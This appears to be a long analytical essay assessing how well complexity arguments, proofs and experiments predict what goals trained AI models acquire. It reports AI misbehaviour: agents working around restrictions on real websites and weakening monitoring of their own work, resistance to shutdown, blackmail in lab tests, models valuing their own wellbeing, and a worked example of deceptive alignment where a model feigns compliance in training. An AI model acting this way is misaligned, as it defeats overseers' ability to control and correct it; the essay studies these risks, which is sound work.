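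These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary training data, because the search favoured data sets whose effects other AI models had failed to predict. The search also used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. But surprising side effects do occur without a search. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic found, only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that a set of business examples used to train it had made it more dishonest.

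Most of the side effects also appeared in other models. When the team trained five more models on every data set, 72% of the data sets produced their effect in all five. The figure was 84% for data sets whose effects all the AI forecasters had predicted, and 53% for those whose effects none had predicted. Some effects did not reappear when the team repeated the training on the original model. The surprising effects therefore depend partly on chance or on one model's peculiarities, which no forecaster could foresee from the data alone.

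Ye and colleagues explain the high rate of resistance to shutdown without appealing to the drive for self-preservation that Steinhardt expected of complex systems. The original model often answers questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and they believe that training on their data sets makes it more willing to engage with such questions.

Developers can also choose data to produce a behaviour they want. *Alignment Pretraining* reports an experiment that varied the amount of text about AI in the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Extra documents about AI systems behaving well reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misaligned AI increased it. Both effects went in the direction one would guess from the data, and later training weakened them without removing them.

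In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and data, and their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' abilities. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise one, did less well.

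This fits the comparison between AI training and selective breeding, which predicts that developers will mostly get the traits they test for. It is weaker evidence about traits they don't test. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues limit their claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

### Do tiny changes in training change the result?

If AI training is chaotic, a tiny change at the start should lead to a very different network. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect*, mainly on small networks that classify photographs. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, changed the copy very slightly, and trained both to the end on the same examples in the same order, so any difference at the end must come from that change.

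The two final networks were compared by averaging their weights and measuring the loss of the mixtures. If each network has a loss of 0.1 but a network halfway between them has a loss of 2, the two are separate solutions with a "barrier" of 1.9 between them. Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. Reordering the units of one network to match the other did not remove it, so the two were probably not the same solution with its units in a different order.

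This sensitivity faded quickly, and after 0.5% of training the same small changes produced much lower barriers. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the original random weights, had any effect. The distance between the two networks also didn't grow exponentially, whereas it would under chaos in the strict sense. Pretrained networks were much more stable than these, although some language models became less stable with more pretraining.

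Behaviour changed less than the weights did. Kwok and colleagues trained the networks until they reached similar accuracy, so the early change made little difference to their overall performance. But the networks processed images differently inside, and averaging the outputs of two such networks gave better results the more they differed, which suggests that they made different mistakes. This resembles the weather, where a small disturbance changes next month's storms but not the climate. Nobody knows whether small changes in training alter a model's goals as easily as they alter storms, or whether goals are as stable as the climate, because Kwok and colleagues studied classifiers, which have no goals beyond the right label.

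Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned language models with different schedules for the size of each training step, hoping to find one that taught a model the same bad financial advice without making it broadly misaligned. No schedule meaningfully reduced misalignment at the same training loss. Together with the finding that different random seeds changed only the amount of misalignment, this suggests that a model's broad character is fairly stable under small changes to fine-tuning. Researchers have much less evidence about pretraining, because few can afford to repeat it on a large model.

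A stable result can still be a bad one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can do equally well in training but behave differently in new situations because they compute their answers differently. The researchers therefore think tests can't establish safety without a theory of how data shape a network's internal structure.

Part of such a theory exists for Bayesian learning, an idealised method that weighs every possible setting of the network by how well it explains the data. There, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

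nℓ + λ ln n,

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss on them, and λ measures its complexity. Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a cruder one, but its λ is higher by 5. With 1,000 examples, the better fit is worth 10 and the added complexity costs about 35, so the crude solution wins. With 10,000 examples, the better fit is worth 100 and the complexity costs only 46, so the intended solution wins. The balance tips at about 4,200 examples.

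Two solutions can also fit the data equally well, like the goals of writing correct code and of passing the tests. The first term is then the same for both, and the formula favours the simpler one however many examples there are. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues fear that this will often lead models to learn a simple, dangerous goal instead of a complicated human one. The formula explains how this could happen, but nobody can yet calculate λ for "be honest" and for "appear honest" in a large model. Gradient descent may also not follow the Bayesian rule. If it roughly does, the goal a model learns depends on the data and on complexity, and a better theory could predict it.

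### Preferences that grow more consistent

A system with goals should consistently prefer some outcomes to others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer.

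One test of consistency is to look for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a formula that gives each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

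where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes differ in value by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

Larger models also had more similar preferences, even when different companies had made them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. The similarity counts against the idea that each training run produces its own goals. But consistent preferences can still be unintended. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

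Results are mixed on the prediction that complex systems develop drives to survive and grow. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values. But they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, and their liking for non-coercive power did not change with size.

It is less clear that these preferences guide what the models do, as goals would. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked for stated preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used actual choices between tasks and again found more consistency in more capable models. But it reports that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to get better work out of models by offering them outcomes they preferred, with no reliable effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) proposes a version of that test in which the task stays the same, only the promised consequence of success changes, and a judge scores the work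 without knowing which promise the model received. It concludes that there is a gap between what models say they prefer and what they work for.

### Steady wrong goals or a hot mess

Whether a model's failures come from a wrong goal or from confusion matters a great deal for safety. An AI that steadily pursues the wrong outcome will work around obstacles, while one that acts at random will cause accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by running the same model many times on the same task and splitting its average error into two parts:

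error = bias² + variance.

A model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question every time, its error is all bias, but if it picks a different answer each time, much of its error is variance.

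In tests on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Even on a single question, errors were more incoherent in the longer half of a model's attempts than in the shorter half. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest.

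Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The paper concludes that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

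The measurements don't support so strong a conclusion, because the method counts almost any occasional misbehaviour as incoherent. Suppose an assistant sabotages its overseers in 30% of identical tests. If we score sabotage as 1 and good behaviour as 0, the average squared error is 0.30, the squared bias is 0.30² = 0.09, and the variance is 0.21, so the incoherence is 0.21/0.30 = 70%. At a sabotage rate of 5%, it would be 95%. Yet the assistant might have the same goal in every run, as a chess program does when it varies its openings, and act on that goal only when its reasoning happens to turn up an opportunity.

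Another limit, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that their tasks had clear right answers, so the models' training objectives probably matched what the developers wanted. Where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias won't shrink as models improve, and Hägele and colleagues worry that it would come to dominate the error. People who expect brittle proxies are concerned about this case. The study is good evidence that current models are unreliable over long tasks, but weak evidence about what they would pursue if they became reliable.

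### Misbehaviour in real use

Laboratory results matter less if models behave differently in actual use. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. By mid-October, according to *Fortune*, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. It then described two more in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring of their own work.

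These reports don't include the number of tasks the agents completed without trouble, so nobody can tell from them how common such behaviour is. In the reported cases, the agents often put finishing a task ahead of a limit on how to do it. Someone who knew that developers reward agents for finished tasks might have predicted that kind of failure. But OpenAI, which knows more about its own training than anyone else, said that it had no satisfying explanation for the monitoring cases. It seems easier to predict the general kind of failure than to predict when it will happen.

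The physicist Didier Sornette, whose group published sealed forecasts of financial bubbles, makes a related argument about laboratory tests in which models resorted to blackmail. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) say in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that these results should not be surprising. Models learn from a record of human dealings full of threats and one-sided bargains, so a model with power over someone and few other options will often do what people have done in that position. This is a complexity scientist's case for regularity in AI behaviour, but it was made after the tests. It would be more convincing if it included predictions of which situations will lead to blackmail and how often.

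### How far the results reach

Most of these experiments used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, fine-tuned on 150 to a few thousand examples. Developers of leading models train on far more data, in many stages that interact. Some problems also get worse as models get larger, so small models can be a poor guide to large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment mainly in the largest models they tested, so a developer who had tried the insecure code only on small models would have concluded that it was safe.

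A more capable model may also recognise a test and behave well for that reason. Internal measurements such as persona vectors might help, since they don't rely on the model's outward behaviour, but researchers have validated them mostly on models whose misbehaviour was already easy to see.

The evaluation group METR raised a similar doubt in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If testing with those methods reveals no problem, that is therefore only modest evidence that a model's goals are good, and it will be weaker still for models capable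 enough to cause a catastrophe.

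## How to weigh the complexity argument against proofs and experiments

Proofs, experiments and the complexity argument all leave some doubt about what an advanced AI will pursue, so readers have to decide how much to trust each. A reasonable place to start is how well earlier claims about complex systems held up. In the table, "forecast" means a prediction of a single event or quantity.

| Claim | Kind | Made in advance? | Outcome |
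|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of all kinds are scale-free | Regularity | For most networks | Wrong: no sign of it in about half the networks in two large studies |
| Removing its hubs would break up the Internet | Mechanism | Yes | Wrong for the network of routers |
| Selection moves cellular automata to the edge of chaos | Mechanism | Yes | A similar experiment found no such movement |
| Cell types increase as the square root of the amount of DNA | Regularity | Unclear | The calculation behind it was wrong |
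| Brains keep themselves near criticality | Mechanism | Yes | Unsettled |
| Deep networks can't be trained beyond a depth that engineers can calculate | Mechanism | Yes | Right |
| Nobody will predict single large earthquakes | Limit | Yes | Has held for almost 30 years |
| Nobody can forecast a particular day's weather much beyond two weeks | Limit | Yes | Has held in practice, though slow patterns are predictable for longer |
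| Slow recovery gives warning of tipping points | Regularity | Yes | Right in yeast and an experimental lake, poor in ordinary lake records |
| The Atlantic circulation will collapse around mid-century | Forecast | Yes | Open, but the method also gives dates for a system that can't tip |
| A formula can date the end of financial bubbles | Forecast | Yes, under seal | Nobody has shown that it beat chance |
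| UK output will be down 21.5% in spring 2020 | Forecast | Yes | Right to within 0.6 points |
| GPT-4 will reach a certain loss | Forecast | Yes | Very close |
| Nobody can foresee a larger language model's new abilities | Limit | Not for the abilities that prompted it | Too strong |

Five of these 14 claims were right or have held so far, and all five were risky in Meehl's sense. For trainable depth, UK output and GPT-4's loss, the forecasters knew the system, or smaller versions of it, in detail. The claims about earthquakes and weather are specific about what nobody will predict, and long records of attempts support them.

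The failures have less in common, and no single reform would have prevented them all. Barabási and Albert generalised from three networks. The prediction about the Internet came from applying a correct theorem to a network that engineers had designed. Researchers missed most of the attractors in Kauffman's networks, and Sornette's group sealed its forecasts without deciding how to score them.

The table's 36% success rate is unreliable. Two of the five successes came from AI researchers who may not think of their work as complexity science, and without those two the rate is 3 in 12, or 25%. More importantly, the cases were included because they are famous or well documented, not drawn at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complexity scientists make 100 claims and 30 are right. If people still associate 60% of the wrong claims with the field but only 20% of the right ones, because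 other disciplines have absorbed the rest, they will remember 42 failures and 6 successes, a success rate of 12.5%. The bias could also run the other way, since researchers are quicker to publish a success than a failure.

### When a result carries over to another system

Physicists can often predict which systems will share an exponent. Near a critical point, the parts of a system influence one another over distances much larger than the parts themselves, and most of their details average out. If the forces between parts have a short range, the exponent depends mainly on the number of dimensions and on the symmetry of the quantity that changes. In some magnets, each atom's magnetism can point only up or down, and reversing every atom leaves the energy the same. In three dimensions, the magnetisation of such a magnet shrinks with an exponent of about 0.33, as does the density difference between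 a liquid and its vapour. In a single flat layer, the magnet's exponent is 0.125. If the atoms can point in any direction, the exponent in three dimensions is about 0.37.

Nobody has identified a critical point, a symmetry and a number of dimensions that stock markets share with trained neural networks. Until someone does, a comparison between the two is an analogy, and the success of universality in physics does not support it.

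Analogies can still be good evidence, but counting similarities is a poor way to judge them. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives two examples. In 1785, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a compound with a structure like morphine's made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and it did. Reid listed more similarities, but the one Schaumann noticed was much more closely connected to his conclusion.

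The philosopher Paul Bartha turns this into two conditions. First, in the familiar system, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the further feature that someone wants to infer. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new system, with no critical difference between the two systems.

Steinhardt's comparison of AI with traffic meets the first condition if the conclusion is about control, because drivers adapt in ways that defeat the planners. But traffic gives no reason to think that a system with many interacting parts will have an unforeseeable goal, and an ant colony's goals are easy to state. On the second condition, Steinhardt concedes that a network's units don't adapt. This is a critical difference for a model on its own, though not for a model together with its users. The analogy is therefore fairly good evidence that society will be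 hard to steer once it contains advanced AI, but poor evidence that nobody can foresee an AI's goals.

Bartha's conditions leave room for judgement. The philosopher John Norton thinks that no general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and that each depends on particular facts about the systems being compared. His view doesn't help the complexity argument, because the relevant facts would then be facts about trained models.

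The encyclopedia also distinguishes an analogy that makes a conclusion more probable from one that only makes it worth investigating. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and wondered whether pointed metal would attract lightning too. He ended with "Let the experiment be made." The complexity argument easily justifies checking whether small changes in training lead to very different goals, but once researchers have checked, their results should count for more than the analogy.

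### Choosing what to compare AI with

An advanced AI is a complex adaptive system by some definitions. It is also a computer program, a trained neural network and a commercial product, and people have predicted some of these much more successfully than others. The probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, which philosophers call the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability face some version of this problem, though people usually treat it as a difficulty for those who define probability as a frequency. For example, someone who describes a probability as a personal degree of belief still has to decide which comparisons should inform it.

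One reply is to use several reference classes. Steinhardt points out in *Anchor Weights for ML* that successful forecasters usually average over many. He also prefers complex systems to humans as a comparison for AI because there are many complex systems and only one human species. This is a good reason not to dismiss loosely similar cases. If control had failed in every ecosystem, market and city studied, it would be odd to learn nothing about AI from that.

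But the average is only as reliable as the weights given to each case. A forecaster predicting what a trained model will pursue should give other trained models much more weight than traffic. Having many loosely similar cases also helps less than it seems, because they may all differ from AI in the same way.

### When the argument itself may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a formula for how far to trust a conclusion whose argument might be wrong:

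P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

X is the conclusion and A is the statement that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if it isn't.

"Probing the Improbable" addresses reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report contains no serious error. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it does, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Such a chance of error is realistic. One safety analysis of a particle collider estimated the risk at below two in a billion per year, but the analysis needed about 30 steps. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance that something in it was wrong.

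The formula can also be applied to the complexity argument, here with invented numbers. Let X be the claim that people will be unable to forecast what kind of goal an advanced AI has. Suppose that a reader who had never heard the argument would put X at 50%, and that X is certain if the argument is sound. If the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that it is sound, then

P(X) = 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

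If the chance of soundness were 50%, P(X) would be 75%. Completely refuting the argument would return the reader to 50%, not zero, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Most of the answer comes from the second term, which depends on all the other evidence about AI goals.

The correction matters most for extreme claims. Someone who concludes from a single argument that good goals are "vanishingly unlikely", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, should be much less confident in that view than the argument itself would justify. The same goes for someone who calculates that the risk from AI is one in a million.

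Ord and colleagues divide errors into failures of theory, model and calculation. By this scheme, Kauffman's count of attractors was a failure of calculation, and the prediction about the Internet's hubs was a failure of model. Their example of a failure of theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which left out heat from radioactivity because nobody had discovered it. Failures of theory are the hardest to allow for, because an undiscovered effect has no known probability.

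### Strong and weak evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people would offer the complexity argument for 90% of the systems whose behaviour nobody can foresee and for 75% of the systems whose behaviour someone can foresee. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, so a reader who starts at 50% that nobody can foresee a system's behaviour should move to about 55%. A figure as high as 75% is plausible because anyone could have made the same argument about a litre of air, an untrained deep network or the British economy in lockdown, and people predicted important features of all three.

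Now suppose researchers train a model ten times with different random seeds, and all ten copies pursue the same outcome in new situations. Say the chance of this result is 20% if goals are unforeseeable and 80% if they are not. The ratio of these chances is 1/4, so the reader's belief that goals are unforeseeable falls from 55% to 23%.

That gives the experiment too much weight if the researchers used a small model. Suppose there is an even chance that the result has no bearing on advanced AI, in which case it was 50% likely whether or not the reader's belief is true. The two probabilities become 35% and 65%, their ratio rises to 0.54, and the reader's belief falls only to 39%. Even with this discount, the experiment changes the reader's belief more than three times as much as the complexity argument did.

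Real experiments don't give such clean ratios, and some would support the complexity argument. If the ten copies had pursued ten unrelated outcomes, that result would support the argument far better than any comparison with markets.

### Arguments that share a premise

If comparisons of AI with markets, ecosystems and brains all depend on the premise that the parts of a trained network adapt as traders, animals and neurons do, they should count as one argument. Suppose the premise has a 10% chance of being true, and their conclusion is certain if the premise is true and 50% likely if it is false. The conclusion is then 55% likely, however many such comparisons anyone adds. A reader who treated the three as independent would multiply the odds by 1.2 three times and arrive at about 63%. Further comparisons strengthen the case only if they provide new reasons to believe the premise.

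Proofs can also overlap with one another, as can experiments. Several of the proofs that nobody can verify alignment in general derive from Turing's result on the halting problem, and concern a checker that must be right about every program. Most of the experiments on emergent misalignment rely on fine-tuning. If fine-tuning is a poor guide to ordinary training, all of those experiments are weaker evidence.

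Ord and colleagues describe a better way to combine arguments, in which each argument covers the case where the one before it fails. Their example is a 2008 study by Giddings and Mangano of whether black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. Giddings and Mangano first argued that several physical theories imply such black holes would quickly decay. If that is wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and charged ones made by natural cosmic rays would already have caused visible damage. If that is also wrong, either the black holes would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Developers would have stronger evidence about an AI's goals if they combined forecasts from training data, measurements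 of internal activity and tests of behaviour in this way, and made sure that no single mistaken assumption could undermine all three.

### How each kind of evidence fails

When a proof fails, the fault is usually in its premises. The theorems about AI are mostly correct, but they concern checkers that must never be wrong, desires drawn at random, or an AI that already has the priorities its designers want. Work in established physics can go wrong in the same way. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the theory but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied most of the energy.

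Experimental results are more likely to fail when someone extends them to a different system. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* discusses the philosopher Daniel Steel's work on this problem. If a pilot programme helps welfare recipients in one place find work, researchers still need grounds for expecting the same elsewhere. Their reasoning risks being circular, because anyone who knew the second population well enough to be sure might not have needed the pilot. AI researchers face an awkward version of this problem, since a more capable model may detect that it is being tested when a weaker one did not. They can partly escape the circle by repeating an experiment on models of increasing size and checking whether the trend is smooth.

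Analogies can fail both by simplifying and by extrapolating. The comparison between AI and an ecosystem relies on a simplified picture of ecosystems and extends it to something made of different parts and shaped by a different process. Errors in an analogy are also harder to find. A mathematician can point to the premise of a theorem that a real AI doesn't satisfy, and an experimenter can train a larger model to check whether a result still holds. Someone who doubts that AI resembles an ecosystem can only study the AI itself.

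### Steinhardt's case for thought experiments

Steinhardt argued against relying on experiments alone in a series of essays from 2022, although his own research is experimental. *More Is Different for AI* introduces the series by contrasting two approaches. People who take what he calls the Engineering approach study problems in existing systems and extend the trends. Those who take the Philosophy approach imagine very advanced systems and reason about what they would do.

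Steinhardt's main objection to relying on trends is that machine learning has repeatedly changed in kind as it grew. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* dates four such changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. In one of them, large language models became able to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which nobody had trained them to do. The gaps between the changes are getting shorter, so we should expect trends to break more often. Steinhardt concedes that his list is probably biased towards recent and memorable cases, but he offered to bet on further changes.

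Thought experiments are useful because they can reveal a problem that no existing system has. *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* works through one about deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues a long-run reward different from the one its developers use in training. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, deployment lasts 100,000, and the model gains one point for each round in which it pursues its own aim. If it does so from the start, training might remove the aim after ten rounds, leaving it with ten points. If it instead does what the developers want until training ends, they would see no problem before deployment, and the model would keep its aim and gain 100,000 points afterwards.

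Steinhardt gives three reasons to doubt this story. It isn't clear why training would produce a model that maximises a reward of its own. A model would probably learn what its developers want before it became capable of such long plans. Detailed stories about the future are also almost always wrong. He still accepts the more general lesson that two models can behave identically in training and differently afterwards, which made him more interested in inspecting a model's internal workings.

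*Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* also describes the limits of thought experiments. They can point to important problems, but they are poor guides to the details. Early ones, for instance, involved a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas Steinhardt expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities. When a reader asked for evidence that the Philosophy approach had made better predictions, Steinhardt replied that he didn't consider it superior. He gave about 70% weight to data and 30% to philosophy, and thought that giving 95% to either would be indefensible.

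In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2. Suppose these three lead to invented probabilities of 20%, 80% and 60% for some kind of failure. The weighted average is 49%, and without complex systems it would be 33%. The weights may also count complex systems twice. Evolution, the economy, humans, corporations, biological systems and other animals have separate weights that add up to 1.7, and Steinhardt elsewhere treats most of these as complex systems. Adding them to the 3 for complex systems could give a total of up to 4.7, which is more than the weight for current machine learning.

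One commenter objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, since future AI will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that concrete disagreements are better, but thought the numbers revealed hidden ones. The commenter's objection matters a good deal here, because a weight of 3 for complex systems is defensible when the question is how AI will affect society, but much too high when the question is what a model has learned to pursue. Deceptive alignment doesn't justify the higher weight either, because the argument for it is about a model's incentives and would also apply to a simple planner.

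### Belief and precaution

How much to do about a claim depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the claim is to be true. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the Large Hadron Collider. If an accident could kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, and society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of an accident has to be below about one in 6.5 million. An argument that leaves a much larger chance of disaster than that may deserve a response even if it is probably wrong.

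*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies the same principle to AI by comparing warnings about it with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Against the objection that the engineers had hard evidence and people who worry about AI don't, the paper argues that the engineers had no large statistical trials either. People who manage risks often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, and waiting for better ones is also a choice with consequences.

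The usual objection is that this principle would forbid almost everything, since someone can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues add that people don't need to worry about dropping a pencil, because without a plausible way for either choice to cause a disaster, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world.

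If complex systems respond unpredictably to intervention, a safeguard might backfire too, so the complexity argument alone doesn't favour acting over waiting. Anyone recommending a particular precaution has to explain how it would help. The argument best supports safeguards that don't depend on knowing the AI's goal, such as strict limits on which files and machines it can reach.

A weak argument changes a decision only when the decision was already close. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would halve the probability of a disaster costing 100. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability without it is above 2%. Someone who already puts the risk at 10% should buy it whether or not the complexity argument is sound. For someone who puts the risk at 1.9%, an argument that adds a quarter of a percentage point is enough to change the decision.

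### The best case for the complexity argument

Complexity science has a better record on claims about the limits of prediction than on its other claims. Its claims about how far earthquakes and weather can be predicted have held up well. When forecasters fail to date the collapse of an ocean current or the end of a bubble, the failure counts against their methods, but it is also mild evidence that such events are hard to predict. A defender of the complexity argument can therefore accept nearly every criticism of scale-free networks and the edge of chaos, and still treat the failed forecasts as support.

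The successful forecasts also support the defender's case. The forecasters who made them had detailed measurements of the system or could set its important quantities themselves, and nobody has comparable measurements of a large model's goals. On this reading, the field's record suggests that forecasts of AI goals will be poor for now, but not that they must stay poor.

The premise that AI systems adapt may also become more accurate. Steinhardt argues in *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control* that adaptive structures could form inside a network. In another thought experiment, he considers a model that does most of its learning after training, while people are using it. Gradient descent would then have less control over the model's behaviour. Such a model would resemble a market or an organism much more than the fixed networks in most experiments do, so the analogy would be stronger and those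 experiments less relevant.

This case justifies caution about extending today's results, but it doesn't fix the original argument. Successful claims about limits to prediction specified a quantity and often a time horizon, while people who say that AI goals are unpredictable rarely specify either. Concluding that prediction is poor for now is also much weaker than concluding that it is impossible, and it suggests that more measurement would help.

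Steinhardt's own example of a sudden change supports that remedy. Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor from uranium in Chicago. With 56 layers it would do nothing, but with 57 layers and no supervision it would have consumed itself within two hours and killed everyone nearby. Fermi could add the last layer safely because he had a theory that predicted the threshold, instruments that showed how close he was, and cadmium rods that could slow the reaction. Steinhardt wrote in 2022 that AI developers had nothing equivalent. Persona vectors and similar tools are a first attempt at such instruments for AI.
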